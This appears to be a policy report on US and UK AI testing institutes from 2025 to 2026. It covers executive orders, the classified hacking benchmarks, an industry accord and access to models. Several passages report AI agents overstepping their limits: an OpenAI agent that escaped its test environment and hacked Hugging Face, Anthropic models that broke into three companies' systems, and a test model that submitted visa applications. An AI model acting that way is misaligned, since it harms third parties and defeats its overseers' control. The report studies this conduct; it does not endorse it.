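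India announced the IndiaAI Safety Institute in January 2025. The institute works through universities and other existing institutions, and emphasises research suited to India's languages and social conditions. It is part of a national programme to develop AI, which also pays for computing power and Indian models. India is not a member of the Network, which tested agents in Hindi and Telugu without an Indian institute taking part.

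China does not belong to the Network. Its counterpart to the AI safety institutes is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which Chinese research organizations launched around the time of the Paris summit. The association links existing bodies and represents them abroad, whereas Britain's institute is a single government laboratory. The association's name puts "safety" first in English but "development" first in Chinese. Britain's change from "safety" to "security" would be hard to translate, since Chinese uses *anquan* for both.

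### Unity and purpose

The argument for the neutral wording is that it kept the United States in the group. The German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?* lists continued American membership among the Trump administration's policies that include safety measures. The timing offers some support, since the Americans were absent from the agent test in July 2025 but hosted the San Diego meeting in December and contributed to the guidance that followed. They might have stayed anyway, because Lutnick had told the center to represent American interests on standards abroad, which would have been hard to do from outside the group.

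Critics of the rename argue that the group gave up its reason for existing. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* describes a shift away from a "narrower focus on institutional safety frameworks", though it still expects the group to evaluate risks. The lack of a new joint test and the limits of the first guidance document support the critics. But the move towards methods began before the rename. In both of the 2025 tests, the institutes said they were less concerned with the models' results than with learning how to test.

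Better evaluation methods help safety even if the Network no longer has the word in its name. An institute shouldn't set danger thresholds if it can't tell a cautious agent from an incompetent one, or a weak model from a misnamed file. The greater loss is in the work that follows a test. In 2024 the members planned to interpret their results together and suggest ways to reduce harm. Their first guidance document stops once an evaluator has a reliable score, and the next one, on agents, is also meant to cover evaluation methods.

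## Washington moves model testing behind closed doors, June to December 2026

The US center published a long evaluation of DeepSeek V4 on 1 May 2026, and four days later Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described an expansion of the center's work with American developers. By 9 June, officials had reportedly told the center to stop publishing its findings. Its new director, Chris Fall, resigned within a few months, the center took a third name in the autumn, and the White House gave most of the new work on frontier models to others.

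### Mythos and the turn towards testing

In 2025 the administration had described safety rules mainly as a burden on American companies, and had used the center's published tests to compare those companies with Chinese ones. Models that could hack gave it another reason to care about testing. In the spring of 2026 Anthropic had restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking skills, and one of the few organizations using it was reportedly the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and helps defend military networks. A model that finds software flaws helps whoever has it first, whether a bank repairing its own systems or a foreign government attacking them, so any government has good reason to want to examine such models early.

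The evidence that Mythos in particular changed minds in the White House is circumstantial. Trump's June executive order does not name Mythos. But nearly all of the order concerns cybersecurity, and it encourages developers to share a powerful model with a few "trusted partners" before anyone else, which is roughly what Anthropic had already done. The administration had also become willing to intervene directly. The Congressional Research Service noted in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that officials had required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced hacking abilities, but it did not identify the model or the legal basis for the demand.

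On 21 May, Trump called off the signing of an earlier version of the executive order because he did not want to "get in the way of that lead" over China, as binarybreakaway (2026) recounts in *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*. He signed a revised order 12 days later. The two weeks around the signing fit the criticism in the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) that the administration has "contradictory impulses on regulating AI".

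### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed the order on 2 June, and the government published it in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3 deals with frontier models and sets up a process with five parts:

1. Within 60 days, the Treasury, the NSA and CISA (the agency that defends civilian federal networks) develop a classified way of measuring models' "advanced cyber capabilities".
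2. They set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA director has the final say, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and defence officials.
3. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building would be covered.
4. A developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, under rules on confidentiality, security and intellectual property.
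5. The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners that get the model early, so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure such as power grids and banks.

The 30-day window ends when the developer releases the model to trusted partners, not when it releases it to the public. Suppose a developer plans to give a model to banks and power companies on 1 October and to everyone else on 1 November. The government's window opens on 1 September at the earliest and closes on 1 October. Officials would then have a month to act on what they found before the public release, provided the developer cooperated. The order caps the window at 30 days but sets no minimum, so a developer could offer only three days.

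The whole scheme is voluntary for developers. Trump specified in the order that the section does not authorise any mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for a new model. The Congressional Research Service said the scheme could miss dangerous models if major developers declined to take part, the criteria were too narrow or the review was too short. It also noted that the order did not define a covered frontier model and provided no new money.

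Under the criteria, only hacking ability makes a model "covered", so a model that gave excellent help with a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would fall outside the scheme. The US center had been testing for both hacking and biological risks.

The order does not mention the center, which until then had been the government's main contact for voluntary testing. The three lead agencies must consult the commerce secretary, acting through the head of NIST, among others, when they design the process. NIST is not on the list of people the NSA director consults about which models are covered. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) drew attention to this choice of an intelligence agency over a civilian body.

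There is also some doubt about how much the NSA director controls. The sentence that gives him the final decision begins "Such a determination" and follows a passage on both setting the threshold and sharing the results with developers and researchers. Ropes & Gray read it as letting him decide what is covered, while Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, read it as letting him decide when to share the results. If Budd is right, a developer that gave the government access to its model could not be sure of learning how it performed.

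On 5 June Trump signed a companion memorandum on AI for national security. According to the Congressional Research Service, it directs defence and intelligence agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to their own staff. The NSA therefore has reasons to want the same models whose dangers it assesses. Its experience attacking networks can help it recognise dangerous tools. But if it finds a powerful new hacking model, it may not be the best judge of how quickly everyone else should hear about the flaws the model can exploit.

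### The instruction to stop publishing

On 9 June the Wall Street Journal reported that Trump administration officials had told the center to pause its public reports on models while the government put the new order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relayed the report and described a fight inside the White House over who should review the most powerful models and how much the public should see. The Journal relied on unnamed sources, and it is still unclear which official gave the instruction.

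The order did not require the center to stop publishing. It made the new benchmarking process classified but did not restrict the center's other work, such as its tests of Chinese models that anyone can download. A short pause would have made sense while agencies worked out which results were sensitive. But by November, three months after the White House said its new tests were ready, the center had not resumed publishing, so the work of implementing the order no longer explains the pause very well.

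The center's total output is uncertain too. The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026), an entry in a tracker that is strongly critical of the decision, credits the center with "a public track record of more than forty evaluations". The number may be right, but the evaluations can hardly all have been public. Between the renaming in June 2025 and May 2026, NIST's news about the center covered evaluations of only a handful of models, all of them Chinese. Most of the forty were probably private tests for developers and other agencies. If so, the halt deprived the public of only a small number of reports, but these were almost its only regular source of information about the center's testing.

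Senator Budd objected in a letter of 26 June to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office. In the letter, which his office published, he argued that open findings help other researchers and that the center's work had warned businesses about security flaws in DeepSeek's models. He did not object to the NSA's new role. He praised the agency's expertise and agreed that foreign governments might steal American models or sabotage them by corrupting their training data. He asked only that the NSA and the center work together and that the center's research be published "to the extent possible".

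His main example was research on Chinese models. He did not make the harder request, for published tests of unreleased American ones, but this was a sensible way for a Republican to approach a Republican White House. In August, more members of Congress asked about the missing reports, according to an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. By then OpenAI had urged policymakers to give the center more money and support, which suggests it did not expect the center to be a nuisance.

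### The August tests

The order gave agencies until 1 August to finish the benchmark and the voluntary framework. On 3 August a White House official said the details were final, as Rozen (2026) reported in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*. The White House invited Anthropic to discuss the tests the next day, and reportedly OpenAI and Google as well. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had visited the previous week to talk about the tests and his company's coming models. The official did not immediately say what the tests would measure or how the government would report the results. The administration had still not published the framework in September.

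Trump had ordered the tests in June, although their timing made them look like a response to two later disclosures. In late July, OpenAI reported that one of its AI agents had escaped a testing environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three companies during cybersecurity tests.

The tests also address only part of what went wrong. A hacking benchmark measures how well a model breaks into a system when told to, but in the July cases, models broke into systems that were not supposed to be targets. A less skilled model might go outside a badly configured test and do damage, while a highly skilled one might stay within its instructions. To assess this risk, testers have to observe how a model behaves when a task is ambiguous or a boundary is weak. The government may have included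 such experiments, but outsiders cannot know without seeing the framework.

Secrecy also causes a problem for developers. Altman could discuss the tests at the White House, but a smaller company, or a university group planning to publish a model's weights, could only ask the government whether its model was covered, without knowing the standard it had to meet.

### A third name

On 29 September Trump signed an order telling federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026) announced the change that evening. By the following afternoon NIST had updated its main page on the subject, now titled *Super intelligence*. By 12 October the center was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

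The order almost certainly prompted the new name, though this is an inference from the dates and wording. Lutnick himself had announced the center's previous name in June 2025, with a list of its functions. There seems to have been no comparable announcement in 2026, and it is unclear who approved the change. The change went slightly further than the order required. Swapping one term for the other would have produced a "Center for SI Standards and Innovation", but the new name also adds "Advancing" and puts innovation ahead of standards. That could signal a priority or be an attempt to keep the acronym close to the old one.

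The order gives "Super Intelligence" the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence, as Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* explains. The change of term therefore did not broaden the center's subject. Researchers usually reserve the word for a system that far outperforms people, but American officials now use it in government documents for everything they used to call AI. The definition may change, as Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, reported that Trump gave his science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to draft a new one for Congress.

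The politics differed from those of 2025, when the administration disliked the word "safety". Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026) quotes Politico's explanation that Trump wanted to rebrand the technology "amid calls to rein in its development". The center was one of many bodies with "AI" in their names, and there is no sign that the order was aimed at it.

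### Who runs the center

The Associated Press reported on 8 November that staff had left the center and that the head of NIST had been acting director since Fall's resignation. This gives the center a route into the classified process, because the Commerce Department advises on that process through the head of NIST. It also means the center's leader has an entire research agency to run.

Two former officials said that people at the center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The officials spoke anonymously to protect former colleagues, and the story does not identify the office. The White House did not respond to the agency's specific questions about the center. The center is still formally part of the Commerce Department.

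Critics feared that political staff could soften or suppress findings to please technology companies. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wanted nonpartisan experts to make policy in this area. Others thought that being closer to the president might bring more attention and perhaps more money to the center, which had a small budget of $10 million a year.

The center seems to have lost independence before the informal arrangement, which only confirmed the loss. The formal arrangement had not given it much protection. The Commerce Department replaced one director in April before he had properly started, and officials stopped the center's publications in June, months before anyone reported the new request. The critics are right that the informal arrangement is worse in one respect, since it leaves no document to show what the White House asked for or changed.

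### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On the day he renamed the technology, Trump signed an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon, which had joined the testing session at Bletchley, did not sign. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Trump called it "morally binding" and asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing". Vance praised the policy of working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

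On 4 October Trump announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to coordinate federal policy. It has four leaders:

- Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who chairs it;
- Emil Michael, the under secretary of war for research and engineering;
- Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law;
- Scott Kupor, the head of the federal personnel office.

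They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. None of the four comes from the Commerce Department, which houses the center.

The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, for deciding how the government should handle advanced AI. Gold (2026) reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that the leaders commissioned a report from the president's council of science advisers on three kinds of risk: attacks on computer systems and essential services, biological and other dual-use dangers, and "model control and accountability". The last seems to cover loss of control, which Lutnick had left out of the center's list of tasks in 2025.

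Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that Clayton and Cairncross run a working group on the accord, while Michael is building a system through which companies will warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The task force's first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Its leaders told companies that late notification and a failure to take responsibility "will not be tolerated". They did not specify any consequences, and the first meeting did not cover new laws or rules. Still, companies that remembered what had happened to Anthropic earlier in the year might hesitate to ignore the warning.

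The original accord had no dates. On 3 December the companies and the task force agreed some, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

| By the end of | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
| December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| December 2026 | Announce a plan, with dates, for technical safety controls |
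| January 2027 | Put basic in-house standards for those controls into force |
| January 2027 | Try to convene independent board members to check that it is complying |

Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), judged that the meeting "adds heft" to the accord. The dates help because anyone can see on 1 January whether a company has named an auditor. But a company can meet all five commitments without passing an audit, because the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The standards are internal, which suggests that each company will write its own. The task force will have only 12 days between the last deadline and the end of its 120-day period to review how the companies did. As of November, the administration had not said how it would check.

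### What is left for the center

By December most of the government's new jobs on frontier models belonged to somebody else.

| Job | Who has it |
|---|---|
| Classified tests of hacking ability | Treasury, NSA and CISA |
| Final say on which models are covered | NSA director |
| Early warnings of incidents | Michael, at the defence department |
| Working group on the accord | Clayton and Cairncross |
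| Report on AI risk | The president's science advisers |
| Outside checks on companies' safety | Auditors hired by the companies |

The center is still officially industry's main contact in government. But a developer with a new model might now also deal with the NSA and Michael's reporting system, and would have good reason to contact the center last.

The center still has some work of its own. The classified process covers only hacking, so the center's tests for biological and chemical risks do not duplicate it. The center can also go on comparing American and Chinese models for officials, even if the public does not see the results. It still has its agreements with developers, its work on voluntary standards and its seat in the Network.

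The accord could give the center a more useful role. Six companies are about to hire auditors, but there is no agreed standard for what an audit of a frontier model should include. NIST is good at writing such standards, and in 2025 Lutnick told the center to make agreements with outside evaluators. But the companies' own standards are due by the end of January, and the center, which is small and has a part-time director, would struggle to write a common one by then. The task force has not publicly asked it to write one.

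### The arguments over secrecy

The argument for classified testing is strong when the tests measure hacking ability. An NSA benchmark can include techniques that the agency knows about and cannot reveal, which should make it a better test than any set of public puzzles. If the questions leaked, developers could train on them. Attackers who read a detailed report on an unreleased model might learn which kinds of system it can break into before the owners have repaired them. Companies are also more likely to lend a model early if they trust the government to keep quiet, which is presumably why the order has so many protections for their secrets. But the Congressional Research Service warned that gathering sensitive details of many companies' models in federal systems would itself attract attackers.

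Critics worry most about accountability. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* objected to combining a classified threshold with a final decision by the NSA director. Outsiders cannot tell whether the threshold is sensible or whether officials apply it equally to every company. Unequal treatment is plausible, because the same administration had declared Anthropic a supply chain risk. Officials could easily use a secret test to favour a friendly company or punish a hostile one. There is no evidence that they have done so, but secrecy makes such evidence very hard to get.

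The Associated Press compared AI testing with the government's car crash tests, whose results the public can read. The comparison works for the principle that buyers should know what government testers found. It works less well for tests of hacking ability, because publishing those results could help attackers, a risk that crash test results don't carry.

Even before June, the public did not see all of the testing. The Congressional Research Service noted that NIST's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the tests or cover all frontier developers. The center voluntarily published its tests of American models in late 2024.

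External auditors could fill part of the gap, because they do not answer to the White House. But under the accord each company hires its own auditor, and none of the five December commitments covers publishing what the auditor finds. Companies also choose and pay their financial auditors, but laws govern those auditors' independence, common standards define their work, and investors can read their opinions. The accord has nothing comparable so far, so an auditor who displeased a client could lose the contract without the public learning why.

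The case for secrecy is much stronger for test questions and unrepaired flaws than for scores, so the two sides disagree less than they seem to. In May the center ran private tests on DeepSeek V4, then published the results and explained its method without revealing the questions. It could do the same for an American model some weeks after release, once the trusted partners had repaired their systems. Secrecy is even harder to justify for Chinese models with public weights, because a hostile government can download and test them itself, and an American hospital deciding whether to install one probably can't run its own tests.

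## Britain's access to American models and its wider brief, September to December 2026

On 24 September 2026 Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the UK institute until American agencies had tested them. British MPs had already complained in 2024 that companies were holding models back. The White House dropped the request within weeks. Over the same months Andy Burnham's new government moved the institute closer to the prime minister and gave it more work, but no legal power to demand models.

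### The White House request

The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A senior official told Politico that the administration wanted to secure US systems before developers shared the models with partners. The official also gave the reason "Because they're American companies" and said this had been the policy for every new frontier model. Politico's story relied on this official and one other person, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), but a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg the next day.

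Anthropic had already restricted access to Mythos 5.1, which it said was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations". The company said it was working with the US government to extend access to other partners, including some abroad. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, acknowledged that his staff did not have access to the model.

It is less clear what else the institute missed. On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted the Claude launch as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. Politico reported only that Anthropic appeared to have agreed to the request so far. OpenAI declined to comment, so it is unclear whether it complied.

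The security argument has some merit, since a model that finds software flaws is most dangerous before the software's owners repair them. Executive Order 14409 gives trusted partners early access for the same reason. But the argument is weaker when applied to the UK institute than to an ordinary foreign customer, because under the arrangement the two sides reached in 2023, British testers work on the companies' computers and never receive the model's weights.

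British and American testers examined OpenAI's o1 together before its release in 2024, so any such policy for every new model must be newer than that. Bloomberg reported that earlier in 2026 the US government had blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. The September request looks like a milder version of that restriction.

### How access came back

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision. American developers could again give Britain early access to their models without angering the White House, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times. Reuters saw the change as a softer American stance on international safety work. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters.

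Alternatively, American agencies may simply have finished their reviews, or British ministers may have persuaded them. The next day, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced that the institute was evaluating the latest generation of models "following work with leading AI developers and the US Government". That wording suggests negotiation, but the government did not describe the work.

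Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) wrote in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that access returned after 17 days, which is the time between the two newspaper stories. The gap was longer for Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had withheld before the first story appeared. The October announcement also does not make clear whether the institute was testing unreleased models. Opus 5.5 and the two GPT-6 models had been out for almost three weeks by then, and tests of a released model come too late to delay its launch.

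### A mandate that needs two kinds of consent

The institute had always needed the companies' permission for access to their models. After September it also needed the US government not to object, and the White House could influence the companies without using a law. Even a developer that values the institute's work has more to lose by displeasing the US government than the British government. Anthropic had particular reason to take an objection seriously, since the administration had declared it a supply chain risk earlier in the year.

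In February 2025, an unnamed Labour MP had feared that Britain would lose access if it angered Trump, but Britain had done nothing obvious to provoke this request. The institute's scope, legal powers and budget did not change during those weeks. Its access shrank because of a decision in which British ministers had no formal say.

AI minister Kanishka Narayan, who had defended the voluntary system to MPs in February, could point out that access returned quickly and without an act of Parliament. But the administration could make the same request about the next model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri seem right to conclude that the institute can no longer count on privileged access.

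### The move to the Cabinet Office

Burnham, a former mayor of Greater Manchester, replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister in July 2026. According to *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026), Starmer had often talked about growth from AI, while Burnham's priorities were the cost of living, regional power and social care. Burnham still reorganized technology policy in his first week, abolishing the science department, which had housed the institute since 2023, and dividing its work among other departments.

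*Machinery of Government changes* (Cabinet Office, 2026) gave the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the government's work, responsibility for AI strategy, the use of AI in the public sector, and the institute. It moved science and innovation to the business department and online safety to the culture department. In September, ministers admitted that parts of the old department had still not been assigned to a new one, according to Koopman's *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo* (2026). The July fact sheet had already assigned the institute to a new department.

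The institute's website was almost certainly out of date on 30 November, when it still placed the institute in the science department, which Burnham had abolished four months earlier. The Cabinet Office announced the institute's senior appointments and its October work, and Narayan writes to MPs about AI from a Cabinet Office address.

The science department had a conflict of interest in 2025, when it courted Anthropic as a supplier while testing the company's models. A similar conflict remains after the move, because the Cabinet Office now both leads efforts to get the civil service to use AI and tests the technology for dangers.

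Burnham also set up an AI Taskforce in his own office to direct the government's overall AI strategy and find opportunities for growth and better public services. Despite its name, it is not a revival of the 2023 taskforce that became the institute.

Narayan now attends Cabinet. He said in October that the prime minister had given him "a seat at the cabinet table" because Britain takes AI seriously. He is still a minister of state, a rank below the secretaries of state who run departments, and he divides his time between the Cabinet Office and the business department. The institute's minister can therefore raise its concerns directly with the prime minister and other senior ministers, but he does not run a department.

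On 23 September, the day before the Politico story, the government announced that Jade Leung would become the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to the AI Taskforce. According to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), she was giving up two full-time jobs for personal reasons, as the prime minister's AI adviser and as the institute's chief technology officer. She would also take a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution. The government promised to appoint a new adviser later. Leung had helped build the institute's technical work, so no longer having her full-time was a real loss for the institute.

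### The measures of 12 October

Narayan announced a set of measures at Imperial College London the day after the Telegraph reported the American reversal. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) compared the moment to 1833, when Britain appointed its first four factory inspectors. He said earlier laws to protect child workers had achieved little because the state could not enforce them, and used the example to argue that governments need expert institutions as well as laws. His critics could use the same example, since the inspectors had a legal right to enter mills and the institute has no such right to examine models.

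Most of the measures concerned preparation for attacks and accidents:

- The government would extend two pilots in which frontier AI had helped to find and fix more than 1,000 potential weaknesses in its computer systems.
- The institute and the National Cyber Security Centre would work out how to respond to incidents involving AI agents, which could spread faster than the emergencies governments usually plan for.
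- Officials would look at how to identify and report near misses.
- The government would support AI verification, meaning ways of checking what developers claim about how they built and tested a system. It promised details later.

The government also said it would explore changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then before Parliament, to protect essential services from AI risks. These included "AI loss of control risk", which the press release on the 2025 rename had left out.

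This is less than a law on loss of control, because the bill deals with the security of services such as health, energy and water, and with the data centres and IT companies that support them. Serious attacks would have to be reported to the authorities within 24 hours. A hospital might therefore have to prepare for an AI agent that nobody can stop, while the agent's developer would have no new duty to show it to the institute. The government had also promised only to explore the idea. In its summary of the bill on 30 November, the Prime Minister's Office announced one coming amendment, a review of whether the new rules should extend to government services.

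### Standards for the G20

Britain will chair the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, in 2027. Narayan said in October that the institute would have a "significant role" in developing a shared understanding of technical standards. That afternoon the institute published its first list of areas that needed progress. Daws (2026), in *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps*, described the list as technical guidance on gaps that appear while developers train and evaluate frontier models.

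Standards let the institute influence models it has no access to, because developers and other governments can apply its methods without involving British staff. The G20 also includes China, and the Network does not. But a larger and more divided group usually agrees on less. The United States, China and Russia all supported the text of the 2026 New Delhi summit, which gave the institutes no new work. A British text with precise testing standards would be harder for all three governments to accept.

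### The directors' letter of 29 November

In a four-page letter, the institute's two directors briefed Burnham on the growing risks from AI (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). He received it on 29 November and had it published the next day. He also read two passages aloud to the Liaison Committee, made up of the MPs who chair other Commons committees. One of its members published the exchange (Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*).

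In one passage, the directors wrote that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They called it "highly uncertain" how far this would go, but said it might lead to recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds more capable AI without human involvement. In the other passage, they said they believed that on the current course AI could advance faster than "the ability to oversee and control" it, though they were highly uncertain about this too.

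Burnham's own language was firmer. He told MPs that recursive self-improvement seemed to have come much closer in recent months, and in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) he said the world was approaching "a dangerous tipping point". The passages he read out contain no date or probability. A warning from technical staff can justify preparation even when they are very unsure, but someone who read only the headline would not know how unsure they were.

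He had reasons to speak besides the letter. He had put AI at the top of the G20 agenda in September, and on 28 November, the day before the letter, he had spoken to Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis. He told MPs that some people in the industry wanted governments to intervene. He also said that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

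Burnham's response had four principles. People must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts must be able to check developers' work, perhaps from inside the companies. AI should serve the public good and be kept from people who would misuse it. Burnham wants the G20 to agree to these principles as a "Manchester Compact". He also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair.

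All this gave the institute a longer list of jobs than it had in the summer.

| Announced | Work for the institute | Commitment |
|---|---|---|
| 12 October | Identify where technical standards need progress | First list published that day |
| 12 October | Plan for incidents involving AI agents, with the National Cyber Security Centre | Under way |
| 30 November | Set out new international standards for discussion | Due before the G20 meeting in Miami |
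| 30 November | Give AI companies independent evaluations of their models | An offer to the companies |
| 30 November | Make its expertise available to other countries | An offer to governments |

The autumn Budget included another £500 million for testing frontier AI, cyber defence, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. The Prime Minister's Office did not say how much would go to the institute. About an eighth of it would be enough to double the institute's planned £60 million for one year, but most of the money could go to hospitals and councils instead.

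Burnham asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help, much as Rishi Sunak had in 2023. He included independent checking among his principles but did not propose a power to require it.

### The case for statutory powers

The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which Byrne chairs, had recommended going further. In October it opened an inquiry by questioning former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic who had left over safety concerns. It then questioned representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and finally the institute and senior officials, according to the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

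In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), its report of 18 November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee praised the institute but found that voluntary cooperation could not guarantee access to models before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when the institute and a company disagree about safety. The committee argued that a government accountable to Parliament should decide how much risk society accepts.

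The committee identified ten gaps in British law and policy, including the lack of a legal power to obtain models. It also wanted agreed risk thresholds, independent checks on companies' safety claims, compulsory incident reports, protection for whistleblowers and a power to stop a release. Another gap, the shortage of controls on how companies use models internally before releasing them, matters more because of the directors' letter. If developers are already using unreleased models to build their successors, a test shortly before public release may come after some of the risk has begun.

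A law might have been only a partial help in September. The committee acknowledged that most of the leading developers are in the United States and China, beyond Britain's legal reach, but Parliament could make access a condition of selling a model in Britain. That condition might have covered Opus 5.5 and the GPT-6 models, if their developers wanted British customers from the start. It would not have covered Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic offered only to American organizations. If a British law conflicted with a White House request, a company would probably follow the request and delay its British launch.

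A legal power would therefore work better against a reluctant company than against a reluctant American government. It could still make refusals public, whereas the September request became known only because unnamed officials talked to journalists.

Ministers have kept open the option of intervening. The day before the Politico story, Narayan (2026) wrote to Byrne that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". In October he promised to legislate "wherever necessary". Neither statement commits him to creating a power to compel access.

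### The case for a wider assurance role

Cavanaugh and Camilleri accept that changing the institute's powers would require legislation, and suggest relying less on early access. They want the institute to help build a British industry in AI assurance, which checks that systems are safe to adopt. The industry already employs about 12,500 people and adds more than £1 billion a year to the economy. The government has estimated it could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030 with the right support.

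Several other national institutes and independent evaluators already use Inspect, the institute's free testing software. Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that, with steady government funding, Inspect could become the industry's standard software and make it cheaper to start a testing company. The institute could also help define what a testing company must show before it checks AI for power stations or other critical infrastructure. Britain's national accreditation body would then certify the companies that qualify.

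They also want the institute to work with the government research agency ARIA on verification and on ways to identify and trace AI agents. In the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science committee, said ARIA's chair, Matt Clifford, had a clear conflict of interest because he had taken a global lobbying role at Anthropic while keeping his public post. His role makes ARIA an especially awkward partner for verification research, which involves checking the claims of developers such as Anthropic.

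The main attraction of this work is that much of it could continue if Washington cut off Britain's access to American models again. But it would not replace tests of unreleased models, because private assurance companies need access to those models too. It would also take up scarce technical staff, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn against overstretching them. They acknowledge that ministers would have to decide to widen the institute's mandate. If ministers did so, they would also have to separate the institute's judgment of a company's tests from any duty to help that company win business.

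### The case for leaving it alone

The government usually defends the institute by pointing to its record. In September a Cabinet Office spokesperson called it the "best-funded, best-resourced" body of its kind and said it still worked closely with industry, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. Despite that funding, the institute could not test Mythos 5.1 that month, while some American organizations were already using it.

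A better argument is that willing companies can give testers more than a law is likely to require, such as time with the companies' own evaluators. A company compelled by law might provide only the model. The business committee partly recognized this when it said that voluntary cooperation had made the institute's work possible and needed protection.

Fear of slowing growth is the other reason for caution. In a Lords debate in June, a speaker who favoured regulation said the British government feared impeding growth and pointed to Europe as a warning, according to Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 4th June 2026* (2026). That concern applies most to a power to block releases, which could keep useful products out of Britain. A duty to lend models for testing would burden companies much less, particularly those that already do it.

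## What the institutes tested before and after the changes

In late 2024 the American and British institutes jointly tested two American models before their release and published long technical reports on both. Neither institute had changed its name yet. The reports name the models, describe the tasks and give the scores, so they are the best baseline for judging how the later changes affected the institutes' testing.

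### The joint tests of 2024

US AISI and UK AISI each ran their own tests on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Anthropic released its model on 22 October 2024, and the institutes published their findings four weeks later. OpenAI released o1 on 5 December, and the institutes published their report on it within two weeks.

| Risk area | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | OpenAI o1 |
|---|---|---|
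| Biology | US: questions from LAB-Bench, a public test. UK: tested, findings withheld | US: LAB-Bench questions |
| Hacking | US: Cybench, a public set of puzzles. UK: public and private tasks | US: 40 Cybench puzzles. UK: 47 challenges |
| Software and AI development | US: MLAgentBench, a public test. UK: agent tasks | US: MLAgentBench. UK: agent tasks |
| Safeguards | US: HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. UK: several kinds of attack | Not tested |

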